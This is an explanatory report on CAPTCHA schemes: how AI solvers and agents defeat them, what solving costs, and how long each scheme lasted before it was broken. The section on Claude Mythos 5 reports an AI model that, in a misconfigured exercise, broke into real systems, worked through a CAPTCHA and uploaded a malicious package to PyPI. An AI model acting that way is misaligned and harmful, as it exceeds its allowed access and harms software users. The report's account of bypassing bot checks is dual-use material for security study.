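A smaller model also did well on two of the types that COGNITION had listed as hard. In *CaptchaMind*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), a separate group based mainly at Alibaba, trained a model with 7 billion parameters on 16,000 generated puzzles of eight types. Training on worked solutions brought its pass rate to 68.1 percent. It was then trained by trial and error, with rewards for correct answers and, on the harder types, for first drawing boxes around the relevant parts of the picture. This raised its pass rate to 82.9 percent, compared with 47.4 percent for Claude 4 Sonnet, the best of the general models that had not been trained on these puzzles.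 The trained model also passed 71 percent of a set of real puzzles.

The trained model passed 72.5 percent of the dice puzzles and 87.5 percent of the ordered-click puzzles. These puzzles differed from those in COGNITION and were evidently easier, because GPT-5 also did better on them. Even so, neither type can be relied on for long, because an attacker who can imitate a new puzzle can generate as many training examples as a model needs, as Ye's group did with distorted text.

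### A solver that learns in use

All of these solvers stop learning once training ends. *CAPTCHAs in the Agentic Era* (Salman and Bicakci, September 2026) describes a solver for reCAPTCHA v2's image grids that keeps learning from the puzzles it encounters. It combines a small classifier with a larger vision-language model. The classifier takes about 4 milliseconds per picture. If its confidence is below 70 percent, or the puzzle requires identifying something outside its training, the program sends the picture to the larger model, which takes 225 milliseconds.

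Together, the classifier and the larger model labelled 85.4 percent of single pictures correctly, compared with 75.5 percent for the classifier alone and 80.5 percent for the larger model alone. If a grid needed nine correct labels and errors were independent, that accuracy per picture would solve only 24 percent of grids. On Google's live demonstration page, the program solved 181 of 206 puzzles (87.9 percent) at the first attempt and eventually passed all 100 sessions. The live figure is higher partly because many wrong labels don't affect the result. The test pictures were also harder, since they often showed several kinds of object.

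Each answer from the larger model becomes a training example for the classifier. After training on ten pictures of taxis, about two puzzles' worth, the classifier recognised 96 percent of taxis. It recognised only about 48 percent of boats, because a yacht looks very little like a rowing boat and there were few examples. Learning a new object also made it somewhat worse at recognising the old ones, with accuracy on them falling by about seven points after it trained on five taxi pictures.

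Salman and Bicakci then considered how the CAPTCHA's operator might defend against the attack. The classifier is public, so an operator can calculate tiny changes to each picture that mislead it. These changes cut the classifier's accuracy from 83 percent to 0. The larger model is a different kind of network, and its accuracy fell only from 78.7 percent to 75, so it could still label altered pictures for the classifier to learn from. After training on about 11,000 pictures labelled this way, the classifier labelled 65 percent of altered pictures correctly.

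The simulated year consisted of 12 monthly rounds of this contest. Each month the operator trained its own copy of the solver's classifier and used the copy to calculate new changes to the pictures. The solver then relabelled the altered pictures and retrained. Its average accuracy on these pictures was 28 to 59 percent before retraining, depending on how closely the operator could copy its classifier, and 60 to 64 percent afterwards.

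The larger model's labelling mistakes helped the solver. The model mislabelled about 30 percent of the altered training pictures, and the operator couldn't reproduce those errors, so the operator's copy of the solver was less accurate and the changes carried over less well to the real one. When the operator could copy everything else about the training, a solver trained on the flawed labels averaged 58.2 percent before retraining, compared with 28.4 percent for one trained on perfect labels.

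Salman and Bicakci say that the solver recovers every round, but it recovers only to about 62 percent, from an original 83. The simulated operator also never aimed its changes at the vision-language model. A real operator might try to mislead both, though it would have to guess which model the attacker was using. Still, the simulation makes it doubtful that a solver fooled once will stay fooled.

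### One agent with four different scores

| Study | Best solver | Task | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, COGNITION | GPT-5 | answer from a still picture, 18 types | 60.7% |
| Chen and colleagues | trained Qwen3-VL, 32B | operate a page, 7 types from its own generator | 84.2% |
| Wang and colleagues, CaptchaMind | trained Qwen2.5-VL, 7B | operate a simulator, 8 types from its own generator | 82.9% |
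| Song and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.6 | operate a clean page, 10 types | 90.0% |
| Salman and Bicakci | classifier plus Qwen, 7B | live reCAPTCHA v2 demonstration page | 87.9% |
| Sun and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Pro with CaptchaAgent | operate a page, 20 types | 46.8% |

A system's score can vary too much between tests for this table to serve as a ranking. Halligan, which several groups have tested, is an example. According to Salman and Bicakci, its designers reported a 60.7 percent success rate on the 26 commercial types. When Chen and colleagues ran the released program on those types, it averaged about 39 percent. It passed 25 percent of the puzzles from their own generator and 54.7 percent of those in the CaptchaMind study.

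Puzzles with the same name can also differ a lot in difficulty. GPT-5 solved 10 percent of the ordered-click puzzles in COGNITION and 67 percent in CaptchaMind, where it got feedback after each step. It solved none of COGNITION's dice puzzles and 42 percent of CaptchaMind's. Comparisons within one study are safer because the solvers at least face the same puzzles.

### What a solved puzzle costs

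Wang and colleagues conclude that models can solve the easier types of puzzle at a cost similar to that of human services. They estimate that GPT-5 costs less than 10 cents per solved puzzle on those types, and ten to a hundred times more on the hard ones. They assume that people charge 0.5 to 2 cents per puzzle, or $5 to $20 per 1,000, but the services that Ousat's group priced in 2026 charged $0.10 to $5.00 per 1,000. If a model costs close to 10 cents per puzzle, hired people are still far cheaper.

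Other agents that use a commercial model have the same problem. Halligan costs 2.4 cents per puzzle. Sun and colleagues spent $16.20 on model calls for their best result. If that covers one pass through Open CaptchaWorld's 225 puzzles, each solved puzzle cost about 15 cents.

Smaller models that an attacker can run without paying per answer come closer to matching the price of solving services. Salman and Bicakci's solver took a median of 35 seconds per session, so one copy could pass about 100 sessions an hour. Solving services would charge at most 50 cents for that many answers, which might not cover an hour's rent for a suitable graphics card. If one card can run several sessions at once, the solver could compete on price.

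### Claude Mythos 5 and the odd shape

The price hardly matters to an agent that needs only one account. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real computer systems during security exercises. The exercises were supposed to run without internet access, but someone had misconfigured them. In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 set out to upload a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software. Capelouto (2026) reported in *AI agents hate CAPTCHA, too* that the model had to pass a CAPTCHA to register the account it needed. The published transcript runs to 1,022 pages.

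Schneier (2026), in *Are AIs Still Struggling with CAPTCHAs?*, quotes Gizmodo's description of a model trying to pick the shape that didn't match the others. In its written reasoning, the model repeatedly went back over the same images and changed its answer, until the challenge expired and it had to start again. At another point, the CAPTCHA had opened in a new window, and the model had trouble working out what to do next. The reasoning also included the possibility that the test might be "broken by design".

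Anthropic reports that the model eventually registered and published three versions of its package, so it presumably passed the test or found a way round it.

The trouble probably began with perception, since a model that could clearly identify the different shape would have had little to recheck. GPT-5's errors in COGNITION were similar. Because of the time limit, a delay could then fail the puzzle just as a wrong answer could. Most of the studies above would miss this effect because they gave the models still pictures or limited the number of steps instead of the time. With worked examples in its instructions, GPT-5 took an average of 92 seconds on a dice puzzle, which would leave time for only one try on a website that allowed two minutes.

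An agent can have the correct answer and still fail if it loses track of the page. CaptchaAgent sometimes failed because the page had refreshed and the element it was about to click no longer existed.

Lack of practice may explain both the hesitation and the poor perception. In Chen's study, training more than doubled the success rate and cut the average number of model calls per solved puzzle from 2.3 to 1.4. But the Mythos 5 example is a single run, and its transcript alone isn't enough to tell these causes apart.

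It is also consistent with Claude Opus 4.6, an older model, passing 90 percent of the puzzles on clean pages. That figure is an average over ten types, and a website may keep serving the one type a model is bad at. If a model misreads a certain kind of shape every time, more attempts will help very little.

Schneier had also read unofficial reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved all 48 levels of "I'm Not a Robot", Neal Agarwal's browser game of CAPTCHA-like puzzles. Some levels require the player to work out the rules as well as the answer. The game is not a deployed CAPTCHA, and one completion is not enough to establish a success rate. But the strongest models in the studies above, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, are all older than GPT-6 Astra, so some of the puzzles that were hard in those studies may already be easy for the newest models.

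## How long each generation lasted

The table gives the main dates for eight schemes, from EZ-Gimpy to GeeTest's slider. Each threshold date is when someone first had a solver that met the threshold, even if they published it later. "On sale" means that a solving service was selling answers. This is evidence of demand from attackers, though humans often supplied the answers. The first two dates for GeeTest's slider come from *Gotta CAPTCHA 'Em All*, a survey by Guerar, Verderame and colleagues (2021).

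| Scheme | Deployed | First published attack | 0.01% | 1% | 5% | Generic or off-the-shelf solver | Known abuse | Withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EZ-Gimpy | Sept 2001 | 2002 | at launch | 2002 | 2002 | none while in use | unclear | Aug 2004 |
| Hotmail text, 2007 design | unknown, 2004–07 | Apr 2008 | 2007 | 2007 | 2007 | none while in use | 2007 or 2008 | 2008 |
| reCAPTCHA text | 2007 | Dec 2009 | Dec 2009 | Dec 2009 | 2009–11 | 2014 | on sale 2009 | Mar 2018 |
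| Asirra | 2007 | Mar 2008 | at launch | Mar 2008 | Mar 2008 | 2013–14 | on sale 2010 | unknown, after Sept 2014 |
| reCAPTCHA v2 photo grids | late 2014 | 2016 | 2016 | 2016 | 2016 | 2016 | on sale 2016 | still in use |
| reCAPTCHA audio, ten digits | 2016–17 | 2017 | 2017 | 2017 | 2017 | 2017 | unknown | 2018 |
| hCaptcha photo grid | by Apr 2020 | 2021 | 2021 | 2021 | 2021 | 2021 | on sale 2023 | service still in use |
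| GeeTest slider | 2012 | 2018 | 2018 | 2018 | 2018 | 2023 | on sale 2023 | still in use |

"At launch" means that blind guessing already exceeded the threshold. For Asirra, this is true only if the website didn't use the token bucket. Blind guessing may have exceeded all three thresholds for reCAPTCHA v2's first grids at launch, because it would have passed about 6 percent of the puzzles that Sivakorn's group collected. But nobody established that Google's marking was equally lenient in 2014.

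For most of these schemes, choosing a success threshold of 0.01, 1 or 5 percent hardly changes the date the scheme counts as broken, because the first published attack usually succeeded far more than 5 percent of the time. Researchers seldom publish a solver that works once in a hundred tries. If attacks on a scheme did improve gradually from 0.01 to 5 percent, they mostly did so before anyone published.

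### The same scheme by different dates

The choice of end date matters much more when it includes a high threshold or the date of withdrawal.

| Scheme | Life to 0.01% | Life to first published attack | Life to 50% | Life to withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EZ-Gimpy | none | about 1 year | 1 year | 3 years |
| Asirra | none | 1 year | 7 years | at least 7.5 years |
| reCAPTCHA text | 2.5 years | 2.5 years | 6.5 years | almost 11 years |

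Asirra lasted no longer than EZ-Gimpy before the first published attack, and less than half as long as reCAPTCHA's text. However, it lasted slightly longer than reCAPTCHA's text before an attack reached the 50 percent threshold. Golle's program, the first published attack on Asirra, passed one challenge in ten, and vision researchers took six more years to pass most of them. Mori and Malik's program, the first published attack on EZ-Gimpy, passed 83 percent.

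The date when programs overtook people is harder to find, because few studies tested both on the same puzzles. For reCAPTCHA's hardest text, people had fallen behind by 2014. Xu, Yan and colleagues (2023) report in *A Survey of Adversarial CAPTCHAs on its History, Classification and Generation* that people read only 33 percent of it correctly in Google's experiment, compared with 99.8 percent for the network.

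### A survey of 77 schemes

Eight schemes are too few to support a general claim about lifespans. Guerar and colleagues drew a timeline of 77 schemes created between 2000 and 2020. For each, they listed the year it was created, the year someone broke it and the best success rate. Many were academic proposals that few websites used. In one, visitors had to hold a phone and make a hammering or fishing motion.

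The survey reports attacks on about 45 of the 77 CAPTCHAs. For 36 of these, the creation year it gives can be compared with the publication year of the earliest attack it cites. The gap ranges from zero to eight years, with a median of two.

The reported success rates range from 6.7 percent, for random guessing on a jigsaw puzzle, to 100 percent, for a slider from the Chinese company Tencent. All of them exceed 5 percent, so any of the lower thresholds would give the same count of broken schemes. A 50 percent threshold would remove at least 11 schemes from that count, including Asirra. The survey reports Golle's 10.3 percent for Asirra but omits the 42 percent that Parkhi's group reached in 2012.

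That leaves about 32 schemes with no reported attack. Nine or ten of them rely on a phone's motion sensors, and Guerar and colleagues state that no study had analysed the security of such schemes. They don't say whether anyone had tried to break most of the others. One of these is What's Up, which shows three rotated pictures that the visitor must turn upright. Random guessing passes 0.009 percent of the time, just within the strictest limit, but a program that can tell which way up a picture goes could do much better than guessing. Another is Invisible reCAPTCHA, which falls back on the same kind of photo grid as reCAPTCHA v2 when a visitor seems suspicious. Guerar and colleagues count it as unbroken even though programs could already solve those grids.

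A designer's own tests are not strong evidence either. CAPTCHaStar shows scattered white dots that form a picture when the cursor reaches the right spot. Its designers tested it against several kinds of automated attack, including machine learning. Two years after they published it, other researchers passed it 96 percent of the time by measuring how tightly the dots clustered.

### What distorts the dates

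Researchers are selective about which CAPTCHAs they attack. Guerar and colleagues note that many kept attacking traditional CAPTCHAs while ignoring newer ones that nobody had broken. A famous scheme like Asirra attracts an attack within months, and an obviously weak one may too. MintEye, from 2012, showed a picture distorted into a swirl and asked the visitor to move a slider until it looked normal. Swirling a picture lengthens the edges in it, so a 23-line program that appeared in January 2013 could find the answer by choosing the version with the shortest edges.

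3DCAPTCHA, a 2006 test with three-dimensional letters, had the longest gap in the survey between release and attack, at eight years. The 2014 attack didn't even need text-recognition software to pick out the letters. The scheme probably lasted that long because nobody had looked at it closely, and the same may be true of some of the 32 schemes with no reported attack.

A solver also works for some time before its paper appears. The delay was about nine months for Yan and El Ahmad's attack on Microsoft's test, which is a large error when the median life is two years.

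The starting dates are no more reliable. The survey dates reCAPTCHA's text to 2008, a year after websites began using it, and the only attack it describes is Google's, from 2014. That gives a life of six years, although Wilkins had published an attack after two and a half. The survey dates EZ-Gimpy to 2000 and the attack to 2003, which gives three years, but Yahoo had used the test for only about one. It dates Google's own text test to 2006, although Chellapilla and Simard attacked a Google test, possibly an earlier version, in 2004. Other histories have similar problems. Xu and colleagues give both 1997 and 1999 for AltaVista's filter, and date reCAPTCHA v2 to 2013, a year too early.

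Version changes can make a CAPTCHA's life look shorter as well as longer. The survey lists three versions of reCAPTCHA's audio test, from 2008, 2013 and 2017, and dates the earliest attack on each to the same year as the version. But the version listed under 2013 had three clusters of overlapping digits, and DC949 had already encountered a similar design in June 2012, so the version's "creation year" seems to be the year researchers published an attack on it. If the three versions were counted as one service, the record would show a first attack in 2008 and a test still in use in 2026.

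The "known abuse" column is the least reliable one in the table because criminals don't publish their attacks, and the true dates could be much earlier. Nguyen and colleagues describe their 2024 project as the first system to measure real attacks on CAPTCHAs as they happened. It recorded only orders sent to paid workers, so it would have missed an attacker with a private solver. For earlier years, the evidence comes mainly from reports by security companies, remarks by operators and the prices of solving services.

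### Whether lives grew shorter

Among the broken schemes in the survey, the median time from creation to attack drops from five years to one and a half. This seems at first to show that CAPTCHAs were broken faster over time.

| Year of creation | Broken schemes with known dates | Median years to first attack | Schemes broken within three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–2006 | 9 | 5 | 3 of 12 |
| 2007–2010 | 11 | 2 | 7 of 16 |
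| 2011–2017 | 16 | 1.5 | 14 of about 30 |

Much of this drop occurs because the survey ends in 2020. A scheme created in 2015 counts as broken only if someone broke it by then, so the later medians leave out any scheme that lasted longer. The last column avoids this problem because it includes unbroken schemes and covers only schemes that were open to attack for at least three years. The share broken within three years rises from a quarter to a little under half, then stays about the same.

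The first group has only 12 schemes, so even that rise could be chance. It could also reflect more interest in CAPTCHAs rather than better programs. Several schemes from 2006 had no published attack until 2011 or later, and some of those attacks used simple methods. The fall in the median from 2 to 1.5 is even weaker evidence, because both medians are 2 without the three audio versions, whose dates are doubtful.

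The eight main cases show no clear trend either. The time from deployment to the first published attack was about a year for EZ-Gimpy and Asirra, two and a half years for reCAPTCHA's text, a year and a half for its photo grids and six years for GeeTest's slider. The ten-digit audio test lasted at most about a year.

The survey is too old to cover a better reason to expect shorter lives since 2025. *LLM agents security duality* (2026) points out that agents such as Halligan, unlike most older solvers, need no training on the particular type of CAPTCHA. So an attacker can try one on the day a puzzle appears. The eye-clicking puzzle that Wang and colleagues proposed in 2025 had no working life by the 5 percent standard, because one model beat that rate in the paper that introduced it. However, no program passed the pure-tone audio test of January 2026 in its designers' trials, though it is too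 early to know how long such designs will last.

If anything, later generations have stayed in use longer after a published attack. Yahoo replaced EZ-Gimpy a little under two years after the attack by Mori and Malik, and Microsoft revised Hotmail's test within months of Yan and El Ahmad's paper. Google kept using reCAPTCHA's text test for more than eight years after Wilkins published. Its photo grids are still in use ten years after Sivakorn's group solved most of them, and Salman and Bicakci describe reCAPTCHA v2 as still widely deployed in September 2026. They think websites prefer it to the invisible version 3 because it is easy to add and visibly asks the visitor to prove something. Google can also keep changing the risk scoring behind the grids. Yahoo could not do this in 2002, when its test was a picture of a single word.

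## Whether the breaks were sudden and could have been foreseen

An attacker can break a CAPTCHA by finding a mistake in its design or by using a program that has become good enough at the task. Public benchmarks, the shared test collections on which researchers compare their programs, track progress at the task but can't reveal a design mistake. Microsoft could not have learned from a benchmark that Hotmail's arcs were easy to remove. Two people in Newcastle found that flaw because they went looking for one, and they could as easily have looked a year earlier or later.

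### Design flaws and general progress

Many attacks combined the two, but to tell them apart it helps to ask whether the operator could have stopped the attack without making the puzzle harder for people. Microsoft could have varied the number of characters in Hotmail's test, and Google could have used more recordings in its audio test. Google had no such remedy in 2013, when its own neural network read 99.8 percent of reCAPTCHA's hardest text.

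| Attack | Flaw that helped | Progress that helped | Kind of break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotmail text, 2007 | arcs that didn't touch the letters, fixed length | little | design flaw |
| reCAPTCHA audio, 2012 | small stock of recordings | some | mostly design flaw |
| EZ-Gimpy, 2002 | list of 561 words | shape matching | mixed |
| Asirra, 2008 | possibly, backgrounds that gave the animal away | standard classifiers | mixed |
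| reCAPTCHA photo grids, 2016 | lenient marking, repeated photographs | image tagging | mixed |
| reCAPTCHA audio, 2017 | one wrong digit allowed | speech recognition | mostly progress |
| hCaptcha photo grid, 2021 | few subjects, all in public collections | image recognition | mostly progress |
| reCAPTCHA text, 2013 | none needed | neural networks | progress |
| Asirra, 2014 | none needed | neural networks | progress |

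In several of these cases, the flaw helped the attack but was not essential to it. Under strict marking, the attacks on the photo grids and the ten-digit audio test would still have passed roughly 40 to 50 percent of the time, and Chellapilla and Simard broke EZ-Gimpy without using its word list.

hCaptcha is harder to place. Hossen and Hei found "minimal to no mechanism" against programs apart from the pictures themselves, which one could call a design flaw. But a site that relies on pictures alone is safe for as long as programs can't recognise them, so the break still depended on progress.

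Bursztein and colleagues noted in 2014 that operators can usually patch a flaw like a short word list very easily. A more ambitious redesign can introduce a new flaw. NuCaptcha, for example, showed moving letters in a video to make them harder for programs to read, and a research team broke it by tracking the movement. A second team soon broke it with a variant of the method.

### Why steady progress looks sudden

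If errors are independent, a solver with accuracy p per item passes a puzzle of n items with probability P = pⁿ, so a small change in accuracy has a magnified effect:

**ΔP / P ≈ n × Δp / p**

With Asirra's 12 photographs, a 1 percent relative improvement in accuracy raises the success rate by about 12 percent, but the absolute gain is tiny at first because the success rate starts near zero.

| Accuracy per photograph | Chance of passing 12 | Gain from one more point of accuracy |
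|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.2% | 0.05 points |
| 82.7% | 10% | 1.6 points |
| 90% | 28% | 4 points |
| 98.9% | 88% | 11 points |

A program that starts at 60 percent accuracy on the individual parts of a puzzle and gains five percentage points every year would solve 1.4 percent of whole puzzles after two years, 7 percent after four, 28 percent after six and 54 percent after seven. Someone who tracked only whole puzzles would see hardly any change for four years and then a steep rise, although the program had improved at a constant pace.

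The same program would cross the 1 percent threshold before the end of its second year, about five years before it solved half the puzzles. The next table gives the accuracy per item a solver needs to reach various success rates. The column for letters assumes the solver can already find every letter.

| Success rate on whole puzzles | 12 photographs | 8 letters |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 68.1% | 56.2% |
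| 5% | 77.9% | 68.8% |
| 40% | 92.6% | 89.2% |
| 50% | 94.4% | 91.7% |
| 90% | 99.1% | 98.7% |

A solver can therefore break a scheme by the usual research standards while still looking unreliable. The generic solver of 2014 passed only 5.33 percent of Yahoo's puzzles, but if those puzzles had eight characters each, it was already getting about 69 percent of the characters right.

Accuracy per item is also much easier to measure than the success rate on whole puzzles while that rate is low. With 1,000 labelled photographs, an operator could measure an accuracy of 60 percent to within about three percentage points, which implies a success rate between 0.1 and 0.4 percent. The same photographs make only 83 Asirra puzzles, and the program would probably fail them all. Even at 70 percent accuracy, it would most likely solve one or none. An operator who counted solved puzzles would therefore see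 almost no successes until after the program had crossed the 1 percent threshold.

Progress on single Asirra photographs did speed up, although the curve exaggerated it. The error rate per photograph fell from 17.3 percent in 2008 to 7.1 percent in 2012, a drop of a little more than half in four years. It then fell to 1.1 percent in early 2014, a sixfold drop in less than two years.

### What benchmarks showed beforehand

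For each of the main attacks that relied on general progress, a strong public result on a similar task came first.

| Public result | Date | Break that followed | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% error on separate handwritten digits | 2003 | six text schemes, 5–66% | 1 year |
| 15.3% error on ImageNet, against 26.2% for the runner-up | Oct 2012 | Asirra, 88% | over 1 year |
| about 95% of single house-number digits correct | 2012 | reCAPTCHA's hardest text, 99.8% | over 1 year |
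| 4.94% error on ImageNet, against 5.1% for people | Feb 2015 | reCAPTCHA's first photo grids, 71% | about 1 year |
| 5.9% of words wrong in telephone conversations | Oct 2016 | reCAPTCHA's ten-digit audio, 85% | under 1 year |
| 73% on the PASCAL VOC object-detection test | 2015 | reCAPTCHA's street scenes, 83% | about 4 years |

The handwritten digits come from MNIST, a 1998 collection. According to LibreTexts' *Recent progress in image recognition*, training a program on it then took weeks on a top workstation and gave worse results than a graphics card can now produce in under an hour. Chellapilla and colleagues attacked text CAPTCHAs with the same network design that had misread only 0.4 percent of MNIST's digits. At that error rate, a program would read eight separate characters correctly 97 percent of the time. There was a similar warning before the attack on EZ-Gimpy. Robinson reported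 that the shape-matching technique behind it had already identified objects in standard data sets with more than 99 percent accuracy.

MNIST has one digit per image, so MNIST results don't measure how well a program can separate one character from the next (segmentation). Anyone judging by MNIST alone would have expected Google's CAPTCHA, with its touching letters, to fail as badly as Mailblocks's.

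ImageNet was a closer match to Asirra. Programs in its annual contest sorted photographs into 1,000 categories, including more than a hundred breeds of dog, and an answer counted as correct if the right category was among the program's first five guesses. The winner's error rate was about 28 percent in 2010 and 26 percent in 2011. In 2012, a neural network from the University of Toronto cut it to 15.3 percent. Microsoft had a year's notice of this result before Kaggle's contest began, but nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the two earlier contests.

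Google had even less reason to be surprised by the 2016 attack on its photo grids. Its researchers had won the 2014 ImageNet contest with an error rate of 6.7 percent, a few months before reCAPTCHA v2 came out. By February 2015, a Microsoft network was making slightly fewer mistakes than people on the same pictures, according to Engadget's *Microsoft's imaging tech is (sometimes) better than you at spotting objects* (2015). Google probably did not expect the photographs to keep bots out for long by themselves, which may be one reason it combined them with risk scoring.

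House numbers were the closest match of all, because the network that read reCAPTCHA's text was built to read them. By 2012 other programs could read about 95 percent of single digits cut out of Street View photographs, while people could read about 98 percent. In 2013 Google's researchers added a way to read the whole number at once. The earlier benchmark, like MNIST, had left out this part of the task, which CAPTCHA designers were relying on.

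Speech recognition is usually measured by word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words spoken. On a standard collection of telephone conversations, the best systems had an error rate of about 18 percent in 2011. Microsoft reported 5.9 percent in October 2016, about as good as professional transcribers. If errors were independent, a system with that error rate would get a four-word phrase exactly right 78 percent of the time. When Google switched its audio test to phrases two years later, a public speech service solved about 90 percent of them.

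The same benchmark was a poor guide to the earlier ten-digit test. Microsoft's public Bing service recognised only 67 percent of the separate digits in 2017. That service was a different system from the one that achieved the benchmark result, and people don't usually speak in isolated digits.

Street scenes had the longest delay. PASCAL VOC tests whether a program can find objects and draw a box roughly around each one. The score, mean average precision, is higher when a program finds more of the objects and raises fewer false alarms. Dai and Lin, in *Image Recognition*, describe a rise from about 30 percent to more than 90 percent within several years, and a detector had reached 73 percent by 2015. The solver that used detection on Google's street scenes dates from about 2019. Part of the delay is because Google introduced those scenes after the 2016 attack. Researchers also kept trying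 tagging services, which did poorly on street scenes. ImageNet's human-level result was misleading for these puzzles, which now depended on finding objects rather than naming them.

### Forecasts made at the time

The 2003 paper that defined CAPTCHAs gave a reason to expect its own tests to fail. Von Ahn and colleagues observed that researchers had eventually solved most AI problems that anyone had stated precisely and publicised, such as chess. But they wrote that there was no way to tell whether the particular problems behind their tests would last. Their forecast was correct, but it gave no dates that an operator could use to plan a replacement. It also came too late for Yahoo, whose test Mori and Malik had already broken.

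They did suggest an order, calling reading slightly distorted text "a somewhat easy instance" of the problems they had in mind, which also included labelling distorted photographs. EZ-Gimpy, which used distorted text, was broken early. But much the same kind of neural network achieved high success rates on text and photographs at almost the same time, solving reCAPTCHA's hardest text in December 2013 and Asirra's photographs a few months later.

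Chellapilla's group was more specific in 2005. It described a "sweet spot" of difficulty at which people pass and programs fail, and warned that it might not exist. The group also predicted that the sweet spot would shrink, because programs would improve and people probably wouldn't. That prediction has held up very well. By 2014, Bursztein's group could not find a letter spacing that stopped its solver and kept the text readable for most people.

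The same 2005 paper was less accurate about its own design. It recommended tests that made letters hard to separate, and predicted that even a simple change of typeface or arcs would mean extensive work for an attacker. The Hotmail version lasted about two years before Yan and El Ahmad separated its letters. The general recommendation was better than the design, since programs had serious trouble with touching letters until at least 2011.

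Chellapilla and Simard, at Microsoft, had also foreseen how programs would break that defence. Bursztein and colleagues credit them with suggesting in 2004 that a program should segment and recognise letters in one step, and say they knew of nobody who had made this work on CAPTCHAs in the decade since. American banks were already using a version of the idea by the late 1990s, in software that read joined handwritten digits on cheques by comparing many possible cuts. So part of the delay was lack of effort, but computing power mattered too, because even the 2014 solver was very slow at first, and computers in 2004 were much slower.

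According to Bursztein's paper, as of 2013 people considered crowded letters the most secure defence because they had "successfully withstood years of attacks". Cryptographers reason similarly about ciphers, but the argument is weaker for CAPTCHAs. Machine vision was improving fast, so years of failed attacks were little guide to whether the next method would fail. Crowded letters also hadn't withstood every attack, since an earlier one had solved 40.4 percent of reCAPTCHA's crowded text.

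Asirra's designers made the most exact forecast, and it went wrong soonest. Their figure of 1 in 54,000 depended on programs being at most 60 percent accurate. That limit came only from an informal poll of vision experts, according to the contest description reproduced by Hugging Face. A program with 68 percent accuracy passes 1 percent of challenges if the website uses no other safeguards, so an error of eight percentage points was enough for the test to fail at that threshold, and the experts were wrong by almost 23.

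Elson and colleagues had qualified their prediction with the phrase "barring a major advance in machine vision". Golle passed one challenge in ten without such an advance, but solving nearly all of them required one, which came in 2012.

### The direction and the date

Almost everyone who wrote about CAPTCHAs expected programs to get better at solving them and people to stay the same, so the general trend was easy to predict. The benchmarks are evidence that the timing was predictable too, because most breaks caused by general progress came a year or two after a strong public result. An operator that tested the best public method on its own pictures each year, and recorded the accuracy per item, would usually have had time to prepare a replacement.

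Dates further ahead than that were mostly guesswork. In 2012 an operator could have worked out that errors on Asirra's photographs were halving about every three years. At that pace, programs would have reached the contest winner's 1.1 percent error rate in about 2020 or 2021, but they reached it in early 2014. An estimate from two data points is crude, but ImageNet's results up to 2011 would have given no better warning of the speedup.

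Comparing each break with an earlier benchmark also risks hindsight bias, because a warning is easy to find once we know which scheme was broken. A fairer test is to look for schemes that people expected to be broken but weren't, and there are a few.

Google's text test is the clearest example. In 2005, Chellapilla's group solved 4.89 percent of its puzzles with a very simple attack and wrote that more careful image processing could improve this rate significantly. Three years later, Yan and El Ahmad still estimated a success rate of only 8.7 percent. A published attack reached 62 percent in 2011, about six years after the forecast. Google may have changed the test in the meantime, and the possibility of such changes is part of what makes it hard to predict when a test will be broken.

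Unlike the other examples, Bongard puzzles were never tested as a CAPTCHA. The solver has to find the rule that separates two sets of drawings. The Carnegie Mellon group once proposed a CAPTCHA based on them, but by 2003 von Ahn and colleagues thought programs already solved them better than people. That now looks premature. In 2020, the best neural networks did substantially worse than people on Bongard-LOGO, a new set of 12,000 computer-generated puzzles in the same style. Such a test might have outlasted distorted text, though many visitors would have found it slow.

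The prediction that text CAPTCHAs were nearing their end has also been only half right. Programs could read them by 2014, but more than 3,000 websites still relied on them ten years later. Progress in machine vision helps predict when programs will be able to read a CAPTCHA, but it is almost no help in predicting when websites will stop using it.

These examples are probably only a sample. Researchers seldom publish failed attacks, so the literature leaves out schemes that resisted several unreported attempts, and breaks look more inevitable than they were.

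Even the abilities of current programs can be hard to judge. In September 2026, Schneier compared conflicting reports about Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra and concluded, "It's hard to know what to believe right now." Both models were far ahead of anything available a year earlier on most public benchmarks. Those benchmarks mostly measure skills that look harder than picking out a shape before a timer runs out, so a CAPTCHA operator would learn more by testing the newest models on a few hundred of its own puzzles.
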